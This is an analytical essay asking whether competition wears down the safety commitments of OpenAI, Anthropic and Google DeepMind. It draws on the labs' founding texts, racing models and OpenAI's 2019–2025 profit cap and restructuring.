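# Does commercial pressure erode the safety commitments of AI companies that call themselves responsible?

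## What does the case for letting responsible labs build first assume?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The best-known companies trying to build it are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. All three are frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. They started out with promises about safety or the public good, but they also compete for customers, investors and researchers. Whether they keep those promises while competing bears on whether governments should let anyone build superintelligence at all.

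### The Statement on Superintelligence and the reply to it

On October 22, 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, launched the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and set two conditions for lifting it: "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon beside the two men in its headline. By the count in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed. The institute also released a US poll, which Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, summarized: 64 percent thought that nobody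 should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. (A campaign's own poll deserves some caution.)

Signatories differ on how strict the demand is. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quotes, calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement of adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it a global ban and contrasts it with the temporary pause that campaigners sought in 2023. Under either description, a lab that wants to go ahead now would have to wait, with no set end date.

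The builder-first argument is the claim that governments should not ban superintelligence, because it is safer for responsible companies to build it before others do. Anthropic has put the reasoning behind it most plainly. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, describe the company's existence as "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", they write, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the ground to developers who care less. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are large, and he believes that careful people can build the technology safely. Neither passage mentions the Statement, but together they supply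 most of an answer to it. Laid out as premises, the answer runs roughly like this:

1. Powerful AI is coming whatever any single lab does, and a ban would fail or would bind only those who obey it.
2. How dangerous the result is depends heavily on who builds it and how.
3. Some labs take more care than the developers who would otherwise lead, and they need to be at the frontier for their care to count.
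4. A lab that starts out careful stays careful while it competes to remain at the frontier.
5. So it is better to let the careful labs build than to ban everyone.

People dispute every premise of this argument. The first is a forecast about treaties and enforcement, and the second is hard to deny if someone is going to build the technology. The fourth, that a safety-first lab stays safety-first under competition, is the one we can test against the labs' own history. If it is false, the careful lab in the third premise might be careful only for its first few years.

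The third premise works against the fourth. Training frontier models is expensive, and a lab has to get the money somewhere. Askell and Carlsmith write that commercial success is "central to our mission", since it pays for research on frontier models and gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms. So the argument requires the careful lab to enter the market and depends on the market not changing it. They also concede that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

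Amodei would object to the word "first", since he writes that his strategy "does not mean rushing to build safe AI faster than others" can build the unsafe kind. He relies on what he calls a race to the top, in which labs copy each other's safety practices to win staff, customers or reputation. He says that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He grants that the opposite, a race to the bottom in which each lab cuts safety because its rivals do, is also "very real". He also wants legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, so he is arguing against a ban, not against rules. But his argument depends on the fourth premise at least as much as the cruder version does, because a lab that leads by example has to keep setting a good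 one.

### Safe enough, or safer than the next lab

"Stays careful" can mean that the risk the lab runs in building superintelligence stays below the level a reasonable person would accept (the absolute reading), or that the lab remains safer than whoever would take its place if it stopped (the comparative reading).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful lab would run a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, its most likely replacement would run 20 percent, and society should accept at most 2 percent. Competition then raises the careful lab's risk to 10 percent. Nothing has gone wrong on the comparative reading, since 10 is still less than 20, but on the absolute reading the lab's risk is now five times the acceptable maximum, however dangerous its replacement would be.

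Amodei's essay contains both the comparative and the absolute reading. He writes that Anthropic could lower the overall risk from AI compared with a world without the company, but also that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". Comparing worlds with and without Anthropic is harder than comparing two labs. A careful lab at the front may raise other labs' standards, but as Amodei admits, "being ahead also accelerates the field." If its presence makes everyone go faster, the replacement's 20 percent is no longer a fixed baseline.

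The comparative reading also relies on the first premise, because it assumes that another lab would build if the careful one didn't. If a ban held, no lab would build, and being the safer of two labs would count for little. Defenders of the labs have replies based on the comparative reading, but how much drift there could be before those replies failed is a separate question from whether drift has happened.

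### How the labs described themselves

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its donors, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Peter Thiel, had committed $1 billion. The founders wrote that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". This is already close to the argument for letting responsible labs build first, except that the founders had deliberately removed the profit motive.

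Three years later, in 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and that it had to be at the cutting edge because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. To prevent this, OpenAI said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

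OpenAI's promise to help a competitor win was unusual, but it left the specifics to case-by-case agreements and named no outsider to judge which rivals were value-aligned or how close they were to AGI. Still, OpenAI treated the clause as a working part of its structure. *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites it together with the company's capped profit, the 2019 arrangement that limited investors' returns and left the excess to a nonprofit. OpenAI saw its own pursuit of profit as a safety problem, and explained that the cap was meant to remove any incentive to chase unlimited value and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous".

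Anthropic first planned to do mostly research. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round, of $124 million, it called itself "an AI safety and research company", and Amodei expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term". It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic explained its purpose more fully in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It argued that the worst dangers might appear only in near-human-level systems and that some safety methods work only on large models, so a safety lab that stayed far behind the frontier could not do the research that mattered. It also warned that competitive races could lead corporations or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems. As an example of its own restraint, it said that it had trained the first Claude in spring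 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and begun deployment only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Anthropic went further in the same essay and described when it would be right to stop. In what it called pessimistic scenarios, AI safety is essentially unsolvable and "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems." In nearly pessimistic ones, the world might halt AI progress while safety research caught up. Anthropic took the absolute reading, which puts the burden of proof on the builder, when it added that people should assume they may be in such a scenario until they have sufficient evidence that they are not.

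DeepMind took a different route and sought protection inside a large company, Google, which bought it in January 2014. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* quotes DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying the sale agreement specified that no DeepMind technology would serve "military or intelligence purposes". 9to5Google, citing a report in The Economist's magazine *1843*, also described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would prevent Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and give an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built. On paper this was stronger than anything OpenAI or Anthropic had promised, because it took that control away from the parent company. But outsiders could not check it. The Guardian repeatedly asked who sat on the board and got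 one answer on the record, in January 2016, when Hassabis said that the board was making good progress and was "an internal board".

Founding texts are partly advertisements, and nobody can tell from them whether the labs were sincere. But they do provide a baseline, including what the labs themselves thought might corrupt them. OpenAI feared the pull of financial returns, Anthropic feared races, and DeepMind's founders wanted limits on their company's buyer.

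### Thresholds and pauses

Labs later replaced general promises of this sort with more exact ones, set out in safety frameworks. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. To address biological weapons, for example, a lab might promise to test before each release whether its new model can guide a person without specialist training through making a dangerous virus. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In this example, a model reaches the threshold when it can give that guidance reliably. The safeguards might be filters that block such requests and tighter security against theft of the model.

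Suppose a model crosses the threshold in March, but the filters will not be ready until June. A lab with a pause commitment has promised to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready, so it waits. If a rival plans to launch in April, the lab may lose customers by waiting. A promise that holds even then is called a unilateral commitment. Some labs have instead included a competitor clause, which lets them lower their safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. Defenders of these clauses usually appeal to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. They argue that once the rival's unfiltered model is on sale, holding back a second one protects few people.

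Anthropic said in 2023 that it planned to commit to developing models beyond "a certain capability threshold" only if it could meet safety standards, and to have an independent organization evaluate both capabilities and safety. It later made a commitment to pause, which it has since dropped. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists as one possible form of cooperation an agreement between labs to pause development when a model breaches set safety thresholds, though he notes that fear of antitrust action may deter labs from cooperating at all.

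### What would count as erosion

Erosion means that a lab weakens its safety promises, or follows them less closely, partly because of commercial pressure. Showing erosion requires separate evidence that the change happened and that commercial pressure contributed to it.

A lab's safety commitments can weaken in writing, when it deletes a promise or makes it vaguer, or in practice, when it tests for less time or releases a model before the safeguards are in place. They can also weaken when safety work gets a shrinking share of computing power and staff. Departures can be another sign, especially when people hired to work on safety leave and give the lab's priorities as their reason. These changes don't always happen together, because a lab can ignore a policy it still publishes or remove a promise without changing its behavior.

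Changes in a lab's wording are the easiest evidence to check, but they are also the easiest to overrate. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI removed "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit. Oddly, the word is also missing from the founding announcement now on OpenAI's website, in which the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The phrase is "as is possible safely" in the copy that Conn (2015) posted on the day in *OpenAI Announced*, and in the passage quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). A missing adverb is weak evidence, and a change in wording matters more when it removes something the lab would have had to do.

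The promise to stop and assist was of that kind. The new principles OpenAI published in April 2026, in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), omit it. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, instead expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. That involves more parties than the old clause did, but it sets no trigger and does not oblige OpenAI to give way. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, reported this as the end of the promise and noted that Anthropic's valuation had drawn level with OpenAI's. That may overstate the change, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the clause in it. It is fairer to say that OpenAI stopped repeating a promise that had become harder to keep, since by 2026 a safety-minded rival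 close to the goal was no longer hypothetical.

Labs could also make such a change because they have learned something, rather than because of commercial pressure. Altman gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI was nervous about releasing. He writes that the worry was "misplaced" and that the episode taught the company to release models step by step and learn from how people use them. This reasonably explains why OpenAI relaxed about releasing models like GPT-2, but not why it would no longer promise to help a rival on the brink of AGI, since nothing about GPT-2 is relevant to that promise.

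Learning can also make a lab more cautious. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment (making AI act as its developers intend). By September 2026, Amodei thought an extra year or two would be very valuable. If experience drives the changes to a lab's safety rules, some changes should tighten the rules, and the lab should be able to name the evidence behind each one. Changes that all loosen the rules and coincide with a rival's launch or a funding round suggest that competition is driving them.

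The other rival explanation is a change in the political climate, which can be hard to separate from commercial pressure, as the case of DeepMind's military limits shows. On February 4, 2025, about two weeks after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Google dropped the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. In 2026, by Turner's account, the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused, and the government labeled it a supply chain risk. Google signed a deal. Turner resigned over the deal and writes as an opponent of it, but the sequence he describes looks more like pressure from a state than from a market. However, the state was also a customer, and Turner notes that the label damaged Anthropic's business with other companies. The public record does not show whether Google would have kept its limits if refusing had not meant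 losing sales.

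## Why would competition wear safety promises down?

A race to the bottom can start even if every lab would prefer that nobody cut safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a small mathematical model of this problem two years before OpenAI was founded. The model is far simpler than any real market, but readers can check every step. Its implications for the builder-first argument are mixed.

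### A race in which caution costs speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, ability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skipping precautions.

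Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds that rival's success. A team with e = 0 does not care who builds the AI as long as it is safe, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how able anyone is, itself included. (Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real situation in 2013, since researchers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.) The teams are then in identical positions and settle on the same safety level, one from which no team gains by moving alone. To find it, let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε. Abilities vary evenly over a range of length μ, so its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Its own win is worth s on average and a rival's win s(1 − e), a difference of se,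 so the cut gains it εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. At the level where the teams settle, gain and loss are equal:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose 1. This matches the result in the paper. Safety falls as more teams join or as the teams mind each other's success more. With five teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, s is 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 80%.

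When two teams compete, again with μ = 1, and both have an enmity of 0.5, the formula gives s = 1, so they take full precautions. If both have an enmity of 1, they choose s = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. These teams would do better to cooperate. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model with a payoff formula, by which each team can expect 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both chose full safety.

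Here, a careful team has enmity 0.5 and a keen team has enmity 1. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could differ between teams but don't work out that case, so the two mixed rows below are a new calculation using their model. If the careful team chooses safety level s and the keen team chooses t, the careful team's best reply is s = (1 + 2t)/3. The keen team's best reply satisfies t(1 − d) = 1 − (1 − d)²/2, where d = s − t. Both conditions hold at about s = 0.78 and t = 0.68.

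| Teams | Safety levels | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two careful | 1 and 1 | 0% |
| Careful and keen | 0.78 and 0.68 | 28% |
| Two keen | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% |
| Careful team bound to s = 1, keen team free | 1 and 0.82 | 12% |

The careful team becomes less safe when it races the keen one. It causes a disaster in 22 percent of the races it wins, whereas it ran no risk against another careful team. The keen team becomes safer than it would be against another keen team. It wins more often against a slower opponent, so cutting corners is more likely to spoil a victory it would have had anyway.

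On the comparative reading of "stays careful", the model supports the builder-first argument only if the careful lab replaces a keen one. Replacing one of two keen labs with a careful one lowers the chance of disaster from 50 to 28 percent. But a keen lab with no rival takes full precautions, because it gains nothing by cutting them. If a careful lab enters the race, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 28 percent.

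The last row of the table shows what would happen if the careful team could bind itself to full safety and the keen team knew it. The keen team would raise its safety level to 0.82, and the careful team's expected value, by its own scoring, would rise from 0.52 to about 0.61, so the careful team has reason to want a binding promise. However, once the keen team has settled on 0.82, the careful team can do slightly better still by slipping to 0.88, which gives it reason to break any promise that isn't binding.

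A safety-minded lab has high enmity if it is convinced that a rival's win would be terrible, however sincere its concern for humanity. Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build AI first is an example, at least toward those states. Even a team with no enmity will cut corners on safety against a reckless rival. If the rival's safety level stays at 0.5, the same kind of calculation gives a level of about 0.83 for the selfless team, because winning keeps the reckless team from doing so. The belief behind the builder-first argument, that other developers are more dangerous, is therefore a motive to race.

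The finding that two careful teams face no chance of disaster also depends on their abilities not being public. If everyone's ability is public, the leading team needs only as much safety as its lead allows, which Armstrong and colleagues put at Δ/e, where Δ is the gap to the runner-up. By their formula, two careful teams then face a 42 percent chance of disaster. Labs that publish benchmark scores know a good deal about how their abilities compare.

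The model assumes that safety never helps a team sell anything, that no court or regulator punishes carelessness, and that the teams compete only once and cannot withdraw. Most of these assumptions make its results too pessimistic. But it also assumes that in a disaster each team loses only the prize it hoped for, and it leaves out the harm to everyone else.

### Speed as a form of erosion

A lab can keep every precaution and still become less safe by moving faster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains this using a framework from Carlsmith. A developer's safety range is the most capable AI it can handle safely, and its capability frontier is the most capable AI it has built. The developer is safe while its range exceeds its frontier. Racing makes it harder to hold back the frontier when it is about to pass the safety range, and leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability.

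In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs that choose how much computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Each lab gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the extra danger. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that beats top human experts at everything. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. Most of the difference comes from the contest for commercial leadership. If full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, removing that contest first would close over 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If the chance is 25 percent, it would close 69 percent.

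Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed, so the model can't be used to test whether labs race. It is more useful for comparing remedies. In the model, when one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less protection than if the same rule bound every lab. If every lab kept racing but had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, instead of the assumed 5 percent, the risk would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under the common rule.

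In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people behave like the teams in these models. They paired up volunteers, who chose each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more at once, but they raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had expected a higher maximum to make people more careful, but they found no difference between 60 and 90 percent. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either.

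Players were more likely to make an unsafe move when their opponent had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to make unsafe moves, but that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Both patterns came from an exploratory search after the planned tests had failed, so the experiment needs to be repeated. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a catastrophe caused by an AI lab would affect everyone. Still, the experiment gives some support to the idea that people become careless when their rivals do.

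### How the pressure reaches a lab

In a model, a lab can be a single decision-maker, but in a company, competitive pressure has to influence individual people. It can do so in at least four ways.

One pressure is the need for money, which a young lab has to keep raising from investors and from the companies that supply its computing power. Because they expect a return, a lab that might shelve a finished model for a year is a worse investment than one that will sell it, and can expect less money or harder terms next time. Its managers can foresee this, so no investor has to ask for a weaker safety policy. As Gallagher recalls in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made roughly this argument in July 2024. They concluded that even a lab founded for safety must act like a profit maximizer to stay at the frontier, and that labs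 would discard their safety policies once these became inconvenient.

The argument is plausible, but it assumes that investors have strong influence over labs and would use it against safety. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs* calls their role in fueling the race "unclear". Investors also lose money when a product fails publicly, so they have some reason to pay for precautions that customers notice.

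Marginal-risk reasoning, which judges a model by how much risk it adds to what rivals' models already pose, gives labs both a motive and a justification for relaxing their safeguards. Once a second lab has relaxed its filters because a rival's are weak, a third lab compares itself with two lax models instead of one. Each lab can defend the risk it adds without having to defend the total. *Marginal Risk is BS* gives the example of ten companies that each add 1 percent to the risk in a month, raising it by 10 percent overall.

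Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, call this the "boiling frog" effect, and add that erosion could also come suddenly if one lab's defection prompts many others to lower their safeguards at once. They found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with safety frameworks used some version of the reasoning, most plainly in competitor clauses. The reasoning is strongest for deliberate misuse, since an attacker can pick the least protected model, and weaker for accidents such as bad medical advice, where a second careless product harms its own users too. A lab often cannot tell how capable a rival's model is or which safeguards protect it, so it may relax its own safeguards in response to a lapse that never happened.

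A pause commitment is also easy to make while dangerous models are years away, and it earns the lab trust immediately. It becomes hard to keep when a model nears the capability threshold, because by then the lab has customers, a high valuation and rivals with similar models. The lab usually also decides whether its model has reached the threshold. It can avoid pausing without formally breaking its promise, either by concluding that the model hasn't or by rewriting the promise. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety framework, on the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under that pressure. But according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company gave this bad incentive as one of its reasons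 for rewriting the policy in February 2026.

Finally, competition can change who works at a company and who leads it. Suppose managers overrule a safety team to meet a launch date. The people who mind most are the most likely to resign, while those who mind less stay and help choose the replacements. Fewer people then object to the next launch, even though nobody has changed their mind. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that people do change their minds too, because long hours among well-paid colleagues at a for-profit company cloud their judgment about safety. It also argues that a reputation for safety helps labs recruit idealistic researchers who then work on capabilities. The post gives little evidence for either claim. Departures could equally reflect burnout or a better offer. Selection can also happen between companies. If labs that wait fall out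 of the leading group, the frontier labs that remain will tend to be those that didn't wait.

### The race to the top

The opposing account also assumes that companies act out of self-interest. Good researchers are scarce, and many care how their employer behaves. When Amodei's recruits tell a rival company why they turned it down, that company may copy the practice that attracted them rather than lose more staff. Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Published safety techniques cost even less to copy, because the first lab has already paid for the research. He compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it needs no visible agreement.

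Amodei also says that labs behind the leader can have this effect, though less strongly. This makes the mechanism more robust, but it weakens the case for staying in the lead no matter what. If a lab in second place can still get others to improve, it can accept falling somewhat behind for the sake of safety.

Williams and colleagues, who criticize how labs use marginal risk, list further rewards for high standards. A trusted lab may find it easier to attract customers and partners, and it has a head start on future regulation and some protection for its reputation if an accident happens. Voluntary practices can also remain in place after a company loses enthusiasm for them. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that he had hoped lawmakers would treat such practices as a "floor" for regulation if the political will was there.

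One recent case fits the account fairly well. In the fall of 2026 Amodei proposed that labs give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and Anthropic signed on September 29, encouraged similar steps across the industry. But this wider effort took government involvement as well as Anthropic's example, and Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and lets labs develop as fast as they like.

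*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while at OpenAI, describes the conditions under which companies can expect to profit from safety. The company and its customers need accurate information about how safe the product is. Customers must prefer safer products and buy accordingly, and the company must plan to be around long enough for its reputation to matter. Liability and regulation then cover harms that customers would not punish on their own. The paper suggests that this combination is the most plausible reason drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though getting to market early is valuable. Regulators, courts and buyers have raised the minimum level of safety to one that most people accept.

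They also give a simple condition for cooperation between two labs. Let p be the probability that the other lab develops responsibly. Let a be the value to the first lab of both being responsible, b of being responsible alone, c of being careless alone, and d of both being careless. The first lab should be responsible if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

With invented values of a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 2, a lab does better by being careful only if the chance that its rival will be careful, p, is more than two thirds. If a regulator imposes a fine worth 1 on carelessness, c and d each fall by 1, and p only has to be more than one third. Customers who avoid unsafe products have much the same effect. But if a lab gains more from exploiting a careful rival than from mutual care, and also does better careless when its rival is careless, then no amount of trust makes care the better choice in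 a single round. Repeated dealings help because a lab that cheats can expect its rival to retaliate later.

Askell and colleagues doubted that AI met these conditions. Buyers, developers and regulators all have trouble judging the safety of a complex model. Many of the harms would fall on people who never bought the product, and some would be too large for any company to pay for. Trout (2025) argues similarly in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market forces reinforce liability for ordinary product accidents but do too little about catastrophes that harm outsiders. A company that could never pay for such a disaster has less reason to prevent it, because bankruptcy caps what it can lose.

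So the race to the top should work best on faults that customers notice. *Don't rely on a race to the top* agrees that upset customers get unreliable models fixed quickly, but points out that Meta published its first safety framework 17 months after Anthropic. It argues that making some labs safer does not ensure that none of them acts unsafely. The recruiting mechanism may also weaken. *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left* argues that as AI takes over more of the work, labs will need to please researchers less and shareholders more. Its twelve-month deadline is a guess, but labs that need fewer people do have less reason to worry about losing them.

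### What each account predicts

If competition erodes safety promises, we should expect labs to keep the promises that barely affect their business and drop the others at about the time they start to hurt it. We should also expect labs to loosen their rules near rival launches and funding rounds, cite each other's conduct when they do, and replace unilateral commitments with conditional ones. If selection among staff matters, objections inside a lab should become rarer after each wave of departures, even if its decisions get riskier. Under the racing model, a lab that began more careful than its rivals should still be safer than they are, even as it falls short of its own earlier standard.

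If the race to the top is stronger, laggards should move toward the most careful lab rather than the reverse. A lab that drops a safeguard should lose recruits or customers and feel some pressure to restore it. Safety frameworks spread from Anthropic in 2023 to thirteen organizations by October 2025, which fits this account. But a lab gives up little by publishing a framework, so the spread is also compatible with erosion.

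Both accounts can be right about different safeguards. Competition might improve the reliability that customers pay for while weakening protection against rare disasters that would mostly hurt other people. The most informative cases are therefore those where a safeguard was expensive, customers could hardly see it, and a rival was close behind.

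## What became of OpenAI's limits on profit?

OpenAI capped investors' returns from 2019 to 2025. Competition should erode a safeguard like this early, because the cap could have cost investors enormous sums if OpenAI built AGI, and ChatGPT users would never have noticed whether it existed. The nonprofit that would have received the returns above the cap still appoints the company's directors, largely because two state attorneys general insisted on it.

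### The capped company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. A nonprofit has no owners and cannot sell shares, so OpenAI depended on donations. Delaware law makes the state's attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice identified OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity" in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

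By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they wanted. They set up a capped-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could sell stakes to investors. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower multiples. If one of the first investors put in $10 million and the stake earned $3 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion.

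To see how the cap might encourage caution, suppose the same investor can back a cautious plan that is sure to return 100 times the money, or a reckless one with an even chance of returning 1,000 times the money or nothing. Without the cap, the reckless plan is worth $5 billion on average and the cautious one $1 billion. With the cap, the reckless plan is worth only $500 million on average, so the investor should prefer the cautious one. But the cap changes little during the earlier years of competition, when an investor whose stake has grown only fivefold still has most of the usual reasons to hurry.

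The nonprofit also had powers that did not depend on the cap. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and advocates from two campaign groups, describes them. The nonprofit directly controlled the company's management, and its mission came before profit in every decision. It had also reserved the right to govern any AGI that OpenAI built. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had a license to the company's technology that excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided never to sell AGI.

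### The board fires Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and some investors looked into suing the board. Altman returned four days after his dismissal. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that most of the directors who had removed him soon left the board.

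This episode is better evidence about the board's power than about safety. The law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI blamed a breakdown in trust, and found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, though people still dispute what happened. The board had the legal right to fire Altman, but it could not make anyone stay and work for a successor. It would have had the same problem if it had tried to stop a dangerous project against the wishes of staff and investors. So the nonprofit's control was already weaker in practice than on paper before OpenAI began to change its structure.

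### The plan to separate the nonprofit

In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan under which a public benefit corporation would run the business. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder with no special say over safety or AGI, and would spend its money on charity in health care, education and science. OpenAI said that it needed more capital than it had once imagined, and that investors putting in that much wanted conventional shares.

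Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review that October, when news of the plan first came out. She worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, after what the Delaware Department of Justice calls "engagement and prompting" from Jennings and Bonta. Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter to both officials, said this decision might be a step in the right direction, but that OpenAI had given too little detail to tell.

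OpenAI kept its plan to remove the caps on profit. In a letter to staff that the company published the same day, Altman wrote that a capped structure had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many AGI companies. OpenAI had once presented the cap as protection against a dangerous incentive, and it now gave competition as a reason for removing the cap. This fully counts as erosion of a safety commitment, because both the change and the commercial pressure are on record. Altman did not explain why the incentive had become less dangerous, and more rivals would, if anything, make it worse.

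The argument about capital deserves more weight. Altman repeated it in court in May 2026, testifying that moving to a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). This explains why OpenAI needed a company that could pay investors, but OpenAI had owned one since 2019. It is harder to judge whether the caps kept investors away, because OpenAI has never disclosed the later ones. Investors valued the capped company at $157 billion in October 2024, which suggests that they found the caps acceptable, unless they already expected OpenAI to remove them.

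The Japanese investment group SoftBank approved $22.5 billion in funding on condition that OpenAI complete its restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). OpenAI may therefore be right that it could not have raised as much under the old terms. Not For Private Gain replies that the 2019 company was only ever a way to fund the mission, and that OpenAI has now made its commercial goals an end in themselves.

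### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions, by Not For Private Gain's count, before agreeing not to object. The table summarizes Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old structure, the first plan and the final structure.

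| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on investors' returns | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Direct control of management | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors, approves safety decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

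The Foundation's 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion, according to *Built to benefit everyone* by Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs both boards. Microsoft received 27 percent, worth about $135 billion, and kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 (Fortune, 2025). That access now covers AGI.

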